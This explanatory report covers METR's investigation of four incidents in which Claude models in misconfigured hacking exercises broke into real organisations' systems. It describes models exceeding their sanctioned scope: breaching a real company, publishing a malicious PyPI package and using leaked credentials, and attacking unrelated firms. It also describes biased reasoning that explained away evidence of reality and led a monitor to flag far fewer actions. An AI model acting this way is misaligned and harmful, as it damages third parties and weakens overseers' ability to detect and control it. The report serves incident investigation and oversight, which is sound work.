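# METR's independent investigation of the four Claude cyber-evaluation sandbox escapes

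## The four incidents and the decision to bring in METR

METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, is investigating four incidents in which Claude AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, had given each model a hacking exercise that should have had no internet connection but did. Anthropic and METR announced the investigation on 9 September 2026.

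METR does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation by 6 December 2026. On 23 November, its public list of updates had no report on the Claude incidents. The list is incomplete (it omits METR's August report on a similar incident at OpenAI), so this only suggests that METR had not published one. The agreement's initial eight-week term would have ended in early November unless the two sides extended it.

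Almost everything known about the incidents comes from Anthropic, mostly from two posts. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. On 9 September, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and gave a much harsher reading of the first three.

### The organisations and the exercises

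METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023 as it became a separate nonprofit. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months and listed investigating AI incidents among the uses for the money. Its president has since argued before the US Senate that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

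METR and Anthropic already knew each other well. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. The two have also worked together since September on matters that are easy to mistake for the incident investigation:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, commented on one part of an August risk report, and worked from that report alone.
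- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.
- Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, for risk assessments in general.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, measures what publicly available models can do and is also unrelated to the incidents.

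Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises in which all four incidents occurred. Anthropic uses such partners because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone and give it an assessment from outside the company.

The exercises followed a format called capture the flag. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret text, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. In one of the exercises at issue, the model had to break into a made-up company's chat application to read the flag, which was the name of a user. A single attempt by one model is called a run, and the full record of a run (the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results) is called a transcript. Anthropic has run such tests since February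 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the 40 challenges in the Cybench benchmark.

Companies run these tests before release to learn how dangerous a model could be in the hands of an attacker, so they remove the model's usual safeguards. The Claude models on public sale come with classifiers, separate programs that watch a session and block attempts at hacking, which would prevent the behavior the tests are meant to measure. When Anthropic later applied three of its cyber classifiers to transcripts from the incidents, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which were still part of the instructions. The models did keep their safety training, as Anthropic was not using the "helpful-only" versions that it sometimes tests. But Anthropic conceded in its July post that testing without safeguards is safe only if the exercise is properly contained.

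### Four incidents and one misconfiguration

The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. Anthropic numbered three of the incidents in July, then lettered all four in a different order in September, so the account below gives both labels.

| Model | Runs | What happened | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | In January 2026 the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, and tried without success to abort the task. It then took over a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. | – | D |
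| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | All four runs took a real company for the fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. They broke into its systems and extracted data. | 1 | B |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. | 2 | A |
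| Internal research model | 1 | After its target shut down, the model went looking for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. | 3 | C |

The research model is a general-purpose prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release, and it is about as capable as Mythos 5. A single copy of Claude worked alone in each run, which took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Which incident was worst depends on whether they are ranked by damage or by the model's behavior. In July Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs had done the most damage, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5 because of how that model had behaved.

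All four incidents had the same cause. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave them access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

The models had different routes to the internet. Opus 4.7 worked in a container (a walled-off software environment) with direct internet access. The research model had to route its traffic through the machines it was attacking, which were online, and the early Opus 4.6 had found the same route months earlier. Mythos 5 found credentials in its exercise that turned out to give it access to the real internet.

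A second omission made the first worse, because none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the models could search for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified this. It also says the fault could have been found earlier by checking every path to the internet before the exercises began, monitoring the logs as they came in, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. By Anthropic's account, both companies missed several chances to catch the problem. The early Opus 4.6 also encountered a fault in Anthropic's own test software. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and issued a command to abort, but the command did not work.

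### Did the models escape?

Much of the press coverage said the models had escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from real systems. Muncaster (2026) used the word "escaped" in the headline *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported on two letters in which 51 members of Congress pressed both companies to explain how their agents had "escaped test environments".

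Anthropic disputes the description. It wrote in July that in none of the incidents did Claude "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment", and that the models had reached the internet "via an open path". It contrasted this with OpenAI's models, which had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out. BTW Media made a similar point as a criticism of Anthropic, writing that the prompt had described a wall "that the network had not built". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, avoided the question of whether the models had escaped by writing that they "reached the open internet".

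The objection is right about Opus 4.7, which had a direct connection. It fits the others slightly less well, because Mythos 5 used credentials it had found, and the research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through other machines to get online. By Anthropic's account, none of them had to defeat a barrier, and collecting credentials and moving between machines is ordinary work in a capture-the-flag exercise. But Anthropic also wrote in September that Mythos 5 "quickly exited its intended environment". These incidents are "sandbox escapes" only in the broad sense that the models reached real systems from an environment that should have been sealed, whether or not they had to break anything to do so.

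The choice of word matters because it implies who is to blame. If a model breaks through a working barrier, the natural worry is that models have become too capable to contain. If there was no barrier, Anthropic and Irregular are responsible for the failure of containment, and the remaining question about the models is why they kept attacking as signs accumulated that their targets were real. BTW Media would put nearly all the weight on containment. It argues that the test for restarting such exercises should be whether the network stops the model from reaching an unauthorised system at all, not whether the model can tell that a system is real. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment, but holds that Claude should behave well even when the other layers of protection fail. Both positions seem correct, and they call for different fixes. Engineers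 can check whether a network is sealed, but it is much harder to establish why a model kept attacking, and Anthropic changed its mind on that question between July and September.

### From OpenAI's disclosure to the agreement with METR

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents, starting on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have been online. By 24 July it had identified three incidents.

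On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. At least those two intrusions came to light only because the attacker's side had kept records and later reviewed them.

On 28 July, METR published an outline of what outside investigators should ask after an incident of this kind and what access they might need. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents and said it was in talks with METR about a third-party review that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models involved. In the same post, Anthropic already described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through its test). It argued that the models had been told they were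 offline and so had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems they encountered for simulations.

The July findings came from a search of 141,006 runs, which Anthropic then believed were all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were too many to read by hand and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search them, a method it calls agentic search. The search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. By Anthropic's account, the agent seems to have missed the fourth case because it was never given those transcripts to review, not because it read them and wrongly cleared them.

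Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Its staff found the missing set, scanned it, and identified the January incident with the early Opus 4.6. This was the oldest of the four incidents and the last to be discovered, about seven months after it happened. It is also the only clear case so far in which the outside investigation has added to the public record, and it came from Anthropic's preparations, before the investigation had formally begun.

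Anthropic then searched again, far more widely. The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, logs from the subordinate agents that models launch, and environments for reinforcement learning, the training in which a model attempts tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. The work went in two stages:

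1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2% of the total.
2. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search found the same four incidents again, and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording allows for milder incidents, and Anthropic has not said how many it found or what severity threshold it used. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) made a stronger claim than Anthropic did, reporting that the company had found no additional cases at all.

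It is hard to say how reassuring this result is. The first stage could catch only runs that left a visible trace of the internet in the transcript. The second relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models, which can go wrong. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it did not fail in the same way. But no outsider is known to have repeated the search, so the count of four is still Anthropic's own.

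The four incidents do not include one that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic has promised a separate assessment of that incident.

In its 9 September announcement, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, confirmed that it had signed an agreement with METR, and withdrew the July verdict. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. After a longer analysis, it had concluded that the models' reasoning leaned towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It named two faults in their behaviour, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The first means that a model reads the evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and the second that it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic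 still maintained that these were more severe forms of known problems and not a new kind.

Muncaster pointed out that the agreement became public one day after the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic withheld a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the AI Security Institute. The timing does not show a motive, and the talks with METR had been public since July. Anthropic's own record over those six weeks is a better argument for an outside investigator, because it missed one incident in its first search and had to retract its published explanation of the other three.

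Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely than the other three because it discovered the incident later and the model involved was an early version of an older model. It does not consider this incident more severe than the others. METR is to investigate all four.

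## What METR set out to examine

METR said on 9 September that it would address the questions in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework it had published six weeks earlier. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users want. A propensity is how strongly a model tends to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can. These Claude models can clearly break into poorly defended systems, since Anthropic was testing them on that, but it is unclear how readily they will do it to organisations that never agreed to take part, and why.

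The framework followed OpenAI's disclosure but came before Anthropic's, so some of its questions fit the attack on Hugging Face better than the Claude incidents. METR also had a wider pattern in mind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely, and wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst ones or at least review it in depth. Investigators would mainly examine what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

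### Why the misconfiguration does not settle the matter

In these incidents, containment failed to keep the models away from real systems, the models attacked those systems, and nobody noticed until Anthropic went looking.

The misconfiguration explains how all four models got internet access they should not have had, but not what each did with it. The research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, while Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that it was online. Anthropic's July explanation, that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, does not fit Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target.

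Internet access alone did not produce attacks either. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real organisations in only six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. In most of the others, the exercise presumably worked as intended and gave the model no reason to look elsewhere. Something besides the open connection must have been different in the runs that went wrong, possibly the exercise, the model or both.

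There is a reasonable case for blaming the instructions, which were wrong about the internet and did not specify which systems were off limits. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives several examples of confusing instructions making models look misaligned. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only a specified tool, but broke this rule when the tool was corrupted, which looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool did not work. In another, a model appeared to disobey an instruction to allow its own shutdown, but turned out to be unsure whether finishing its maths problems took priority.

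The Claude runs partly resemble these cases. Two of the models lost their targets partway through, and one of those tried to abort with a command that did not work. If confusion fully explains the attacks, a model should stop once someone clears it up. Anthropic's own tests suggest that this holds much more for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5, so a single conclusion may not fit all four incidents.

The failure of detection has had less attention than the other two, though measured by delay it was worse at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Detection also depends partly on how the models behave. Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

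METR's framework mainly addresses the models' failure. It covers containment and detection only as far as investigators need to establish the conditions of an incident and the safeguards in place. It does not cover why Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the network, or why nobody read the logs sooner. This emphasis is defensible because researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents like the one at OpenAI as agents become more capable. But METR is unlikely to settle the questions about containment, which BTW Media considers the most important issue.

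### What the behaviour was and how general it is

The Decoder gives the fullest public account of METR's questions and divides them into two groups. The first concerns the scope and character of the misbehaviour.

METR would first ask which models were involved and under what conditions. Anthropic has identified the models, although it describes one only as an internal, general-purpose research model. The conditions are harder to identify, because in at least two runs the faulty prompts coincided with a target that had become unreachable. Anthropic concedes that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. A useful answer would establish which of these conditions mattered, for example by comparing the seven runs with others in which the model also had internet access but attacked nobody outside the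 exercise.

As an outsider, METR could also check Anthropic's count of four incidents by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts. It could then report how many lesser incidents there were and how serious an incident had to be for Anthropic to count it.

Another question is what safeguards were active. An answer would list what was monitoring each run at the time, what it flagged, if anything, and whether a person saw any alert. Anthropic has since tested whether its current monitors and classifiers would have caught the incidents. Those tests are useful, but they do not show why nothing caught the incidents in January or in the months after.

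METR also wants to know how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident. For the Claude runs, this requires a timeline of when each sign that the target was real appeared, how the model interpreted it, and what the model did next. The question for Mythos 5 and the research model is whether they really believed they were in a simulation, and for Opus 4.7 it is why the model hardly ever asked whether it had permission. A model's written reasoning alone cannot settle either question, because models do not always write down everything that affects their actions.

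METR set out to examine whether the agent took active steps to deceive people. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. An outsider could test this by checking the logs for deleted records, false statements in the models' reports and reasoning that seems written for an observer. It would help if METR separated deceiving the developer from deceiving outsiders. Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public repository where people expect ordinary software, which is deceptive towards anyone who installs it. But tricking a target is also a normal part of hacking, which Anthropic had told the model to do. Hiding its conduct from Anthropic would be different and more worrying.

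The question of whether copies of a model colluded arises more naturally from the OpenAI case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents in that case used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Anthropic says each copy of Claude worked alone, so the answer may be short, but it still needs checking, particularly for the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company. If those runs had no contact with one another, they made the same mistake independently, which suggests it was not a fluke.

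The hardest question in this group is whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. To answer it, investigators would have to rerun the models under changed conditions, such as a more obviously real target or greater likely harm, and measure how often each model goes ahead. Records of the incidents are not enough because they only cover what the models did in the original circumstances. Reruns would also show whether the research model's decision to stop was typical or a matter of luck. Investigators should report a rate for each model under stated conditions, because one alarming or reassuring run is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave.

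The investigation should also address how far the behaviour extends beyond hacking exercises. Anthropic believes it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. To test that, METR would need to look at other kinds of work in which a model could get past an obstacle by harming someone, and see whether it interprets the evidence in the same self-serving way. If it does, the incidents would be evidence of a general tendency in Claude. If not, they may have more to do with a company telling a model to attack and then giving it the wrong network.

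### What caused it and whether the fixes would work

The second group of questions is about root causes, and METR asks whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. To answer this convincingly in the Claude case, investigators would need to identify training tasks on which a model scored better by ignoring inconvenient evidence or going beyond what it was allowed to do, and show that the behaviour became more common as training on those tasks continued. The best evidence would come from an ablation, in which researchers train a model without the suspect material and see whether the behaviour goes away.

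Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and did not find a definitive one. If a thorough search would probably have found a single faulty set of tasks, finding nothing is some evidence that the cause is more diffuse, perhaps a general habit of persistence that many tasks reward a little. A shallow search would provide little evidence either way. Even if METR also finds no single cause, it could help by explaining what its methods could have detected.

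METR also asks whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and the two answers may well differ for the Claude incidents. They were unexpected, since Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They may not have been sudden, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real third party by January 2026 and Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Investigators could run the same test on successive models, and on copies saved at different stages of training, to see whether the rate climbs gradually or jumps. The difference matters because a company has some chance of catching a gradual increase through regular testing, but a jump could appear in the next model with no warning.

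Finally, METR asks whether Anthropic's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root causes. The measures target all three failures described above. To improve containment, Anthropic has hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. To improve detection, it has introduced more thorough monitoring. To improve the models' behaviour, it is removing training environments that encourage misalignment, expanding its alignment training, and adding pre-release tests, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no solution in scope.

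Isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents but left the models just as willing to attack. By METR's standard, it is a good precaution that does not address the root cause. The changes to training aim at the cause, but evidence that they work is harder to get. A fall in attacks on the new tests might only mean that the models have learned to handle exercises of that kind. Stronger evidence would be fewer attacks in situations that are unlike those used in training and that the models do not take for tests. The second condition is hard to meet. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models attacked less often, but whenever they did attack, they had first stated (correctly) that the environment was simulated.

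METR is asking about the root causes of the escapes. It is possible to show that a fix works without knowing what caused the problem, but until someone identifies a root cause, confidence in the fixes has to rest on how widely Anthropic or METR has tested them.

### What the investigation covers and leaves out

The investigation covers all four incidents, and METR may also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It needs these to answer many of its broader questions about the models' alignment, because the seven runs alone cannot show how common the behaviour is or when it began. METR's work at OpenAI had a narrower remit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR explicitly said that work would be brief and not a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

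According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower early ones could give the public basic facts sooner. Anthropic's initial agreement covers eight weeks, which is within that range, but an ablation that requires retraining a large model could take up a good part of that time.

The investigation appears to exclude legal liability and Irregular's own conduct. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July review, and Anthropic said then that it was also conducting its own investigation. METR will presumably have to describe how the exercises worked, but none of its published questions is about whether Irregular or Anthropic took enough care. METR may establish facts that matter to the affected organisations, such as what a model did in their systems and what it had reason to know, but courts or regulators would decide who owes them anything.

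The incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5 is not among the four either. Its transcripts would be valuable to METR because they come from a different tester working with the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. Similar conduct there would be harder to attribute to one firm's exercises. But there is no public sign that METR will examine the transcripts in this investigation, or that METR and Anthropic have added any later incident to it.

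## What access METR has and what it may publish

Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have published the text of their agreement. Most of what the public knows about it comes from one paragraph in the alignment assessment that Anthropic, the company under investigation, posted on 9 September. That paragraph omits two important terms: whether METR may run the models, and who makes the final decision on what METR publishes.

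### The September agreement

Anthropic said METR's "wide-ranging" access includes transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and conversations with Anthropic employees, whom the company will allow to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

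The permission for staff to speak freely is valuable because employees of AI companies normally owe their employer confidentiality, and without it an outside interviewer would hear little that was not already public. METR could now ask questions that the transcripts can't answer, such as what the people who arranged the exercises with Irregular thought they had agreed about the network, or how a whole set of transcripts was left out of the July search. But Anthropic has not said whether METR can choose whom to interview, and it cannot waive confidentiality on behalf of Irregular, whose staff know what Irregular thought had been agreed.

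How much METR gains from the wider set of transcripts depends on how it can search them. Reading just the 9.2 million that Anthropic's second search flagged for review would take one person more than 17 years, at one a minute, day and night. METR will have to read a sample or search with an AI model, as Anthropic did. Anthropic may be paying for any model searches. It gave METR free tokens to use its models for a separate assessment of AI research speed-up, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

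Who assembles the transcripts also matters, because Anthropic's July search missed the set that contained the fourth incident. If METR receives only a collection that Anthropic has assembled, that collection could have a similar gap, which METR would not find however carefully it read. If METR can query Anthropic's storage directly, it might find files that Anthropic overlooked. Anthropic's summary is compatible with either arrangement.

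Anthropic published one of the transcripts, from the Mythos 5 run, so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can read it without an agreement, so outsiders will be able to compare METR's account of that incident with the original.

Under the July proposal, METR would have received all the transcripts and run the models. The September terms add interviews, expressly include transcripts from other periods, and cover the fourth incident, but the September summary does not mention running the models.

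This omission may mean little. Anthropic introduced its two examples with the word "including", so the list is not complete, and METR would have had good reason to object if Anthropic had quietly withdrawn a public offer. Still, the July offer was part of a proposal under discussion, so it may not be a term of the agreement they later signed.

InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was working with METR "to audit evaluation environments", which sounds like a check on containment. But METR's published questions are mostly about why the models behaved as they did, so either InfoQ's description was imprecise or the plan expanded.

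### Whether the eight weeks became longer

It is not publicly known whether the term was extended. Anthropic did not give a start date, but if the term began on the day of the announcement, it was due to end on 4 November. METR's *Updates* page, which is incomplete, had no notice of an extension on 23 November. A copy of METR's home page from 16 November featured its investigation of the OpenAI incident and had nothing about the Claude ones. METR might not announce an extension of a few weeks on either page.

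The speed-up assessment offers a rough comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its results a week later, on 5 November. If the incident investigation had ended after eight weeks and METR had written it up as quickly, a report would have come out in mid-November. Apparently none had appeared by early December, which fits an extension slightly better than an investigation that ended on time. This is weak evidence, because a report about break-ins at other organisations could well take longer to prepare, particularly if METR gives those organisations a chance to comment.

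The same comparison gives some idea of how much work METR could do in eight weeks. The speed-up assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. With the same staffing, eight weeks would be about 20 person-weeks. That might be enough to read seven long transcripts closely and rerun parts of them, but it seems too little to trace a behaviour through the training of four models. METR has not said how many people it assigned to the incidents, and for most of the eight weeks it also had the other team at Anthropic.

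An extension requires mutual agreement, so Anthropic could formally end METR's access when the term runs out. This is unlikely, because Anthropic said in a blog post that it intends to allow as much time as necessary, and refusing after that would be embarrassing. However, the post does not bind Anthropic as a contract would.

### Access needed and access granted

METR's July framework, which predates its agreement with Anthropic, sets out the access a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder lists four kinds of access, plus an experiment that METR thought would be helpful. The table compares these with what Anthropic has made public about the incident investigation.

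| What METR asked for | What it would allow | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | Measuring how often each model attacks, and what changes the rate | Not stated in September; Anthropic proposed it in July |
| Complete transcripts or the test environments | Reconstructing each incident | Transcripts granted; environments not stated |
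| Interviews with staff | Learning what people knew, decided and overlooked | Granted |
| Running classifiers over the training data | Counting how often similar incidents occurred during training | Not stated |
| Ablations (desirable, not essential) | Testing whether particular training data caused the behaviour | Not stated |

Anthropic has not publicly refused anything on this list. The access it has clearly granted is enough for METR to establish what happened. Anthropic has not said whether METR gets the items it would need to work out how the models tend to behave and why.

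METR cannot get around the first gap by using the models that Anthropic sells. Anthropic does not sell the research model or the early version of Opus 4.6, which was saved partway through development, so METR can run these two only if Anthropic lets it. Anthropic does sell Opus 4.7, but with the safeguards it had removed for the exercises. When Anthropic's classifiers were run on the incident transcripts, the instructions alone triggered them, so if a customer tried to repeat the exercise, the session would probably be blocked before the model did anything. METR would need versions of the models without those classifiers.

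METR would also need the right harness, the software around the models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of its harness. The January incident is a good example, because the early Opus 4.6 tried to abort and the command failed. If METR reran that model in a harness with a working abort command, it might see the model stop and learn little about what the model does when it cannot abort.

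For that reason, transcripts are not always a good substitute for environments, even though METR lists them as alternatives. With a transcript, researchers can reconstruct what a model did. They can also do a short form of resampling, in which they restart the model at a chosen point and look at its next action. To follow the model any further, they need something that responds to its commands as the original network did. They cannot use the real companies' systems again, so they need either the original environment with a simulated internet attached or a replica of the whole setup.

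METR's list of access, as The Decoder gives it, does not include the models' internals. Anthropic based part of its assessment on interpretability, the analysis of activity inside a model while it works, and found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote did not always match its internal state. Researchers can run a model and read everything it writes without being able to see that activity. To check this part of Anthropic's case, METR would need access to the internals or would have to ask Anthropic's staff to run the analyses. Solaiman similarly said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

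Training data is probably the most sensitive item. An outsider would need to see it to check Anthropic's report that it found no definitive cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. METR may already have access to some of it. Anthropic's wide search in August included reinforcement learning environments, so the transcripts "beyond the window" could include records of models in training. METR could use those records to count how often a model explained away inconvenient evidence. To know whether training encouraged this, METR would also need the scores the model received, and Anthropic has not said whether METR can see them.

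METR could not do an ablation with read access alone, because an ablation requires retraining a model. That would take Anthropic's computers and almost certainly its engineers, so in practice METR would be asking the company to run the experiment for it.

A company may have legitimate reasons to be careful with some of this. On 31 August, nine days before the agreement became public, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Still, Anthropic would reasonably want to keep on its own machines a model that has broken into several organisations and has had its safeguards removed. This concern is no reason to limit what METR sees, and the arrangement Anthropic announced in October addresses it by bringing METR's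 staff inside the company.

### The October arrangement

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace. They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

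METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a passage does. How well this protects METR's findings therefore depends on how the categories are worded. It is easy to tell what "the names of affected customers" covers, whereas "information about training" could cover most of a report on what caused a model's behaviour.

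Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way to be accountable for information it does not want to publish. It said some of this information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic linked the plan to its September commitment to stronger outside assessment and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies.

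The available documents suggest, but do not establish, that the incident investigation runs alongside the October arrangement under its own agreement. These terms may therefore not apply to it, even though it involves the same two organisations and was probably still under way in October.

Anthropic signed the incident agreement at least five weeks before the October announcement and gave it a separate time limit. It described the October access as a means of producing risk assessments, and the past work it cited was METR's reviews of its risk reports. METR's other projects also show that the terms differ from one engagement to the next, even when METR publishes the results within weeks of each other:

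| Engagement | METR's access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, published 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Speed-up assessment and the review that went with it, published 5 November | Extensive non-public data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
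| Arrangement announced on 15 October | Employee-like, for six people | No veto; redactions only in set categories |
| Incident investigation, announced on 9 September | Transcripts and staff; the rest not stated | Not stated |

The misalignment review had the most restrictive terms. Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic had engaged them before the October announcement and that they did not have the access it described. They expected future engagements to have different terms. The incident investigation also began before the announcement, so it is unclear whether it counts as one of those future engagements.

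METR published its speed-up assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced that redactions would be limited to set categories, yet Anthropic still had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. This is probably because the work had started in August, under earlier terms. If so, readers can't infer which rules applied to METR's incident report from its publication date. The agreement for the incident investigation may have had good publication terms from the start, or METR and Anthropic may have updated it since, but it isn't safe to assume that the no-veto rule covers the report until one of them confirms it.

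The two arrangements may overlap. If any of the six embedded staff also work on the incidents, they could see far more than the September agreement provides for. This would help them understand what happened, but the agreement might not clearly give them the right to publish what they learned while embedded.

### What METR discloses about its terms

METR sets out its policy for telling readers about such restrictions in "Our approach to working with AI companies", dated 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR describes the document as its current principles for the risk assessments it carries out with AI developers.

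METR applied it in both reports from 5 November, which open with a redaction summary explaining what Anthropic was entitled to remove. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. In the speed-up assessment, where Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has a shorter redaction summary, with a statement that the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

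Under these rules, Anthropic can remove a fact from a report but cannot hide the removal, so readers can lower their confidence in findings that rest on evidence they cannot see. METR acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. In those cases, readers know that something is missing but have only a vague idea of what.

METR also discloses influence that falls short of redaction. In the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had removed nothing and that their conclusions had not changed during its review of the text, but that they had made minor changes in response to its feedback. This disclosure is useful because a company that can veto a report may not need to redact it if the authors soften it first.

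METR published the policy five weeks after the incident agreement, and doing so did not change the signed contract. But the speed-up assessment had also begun before the policy existed, and METR still had the right to comment on redactions there. METR is unlikely to have accepted less for an investigation it had been publicly asking for since July.

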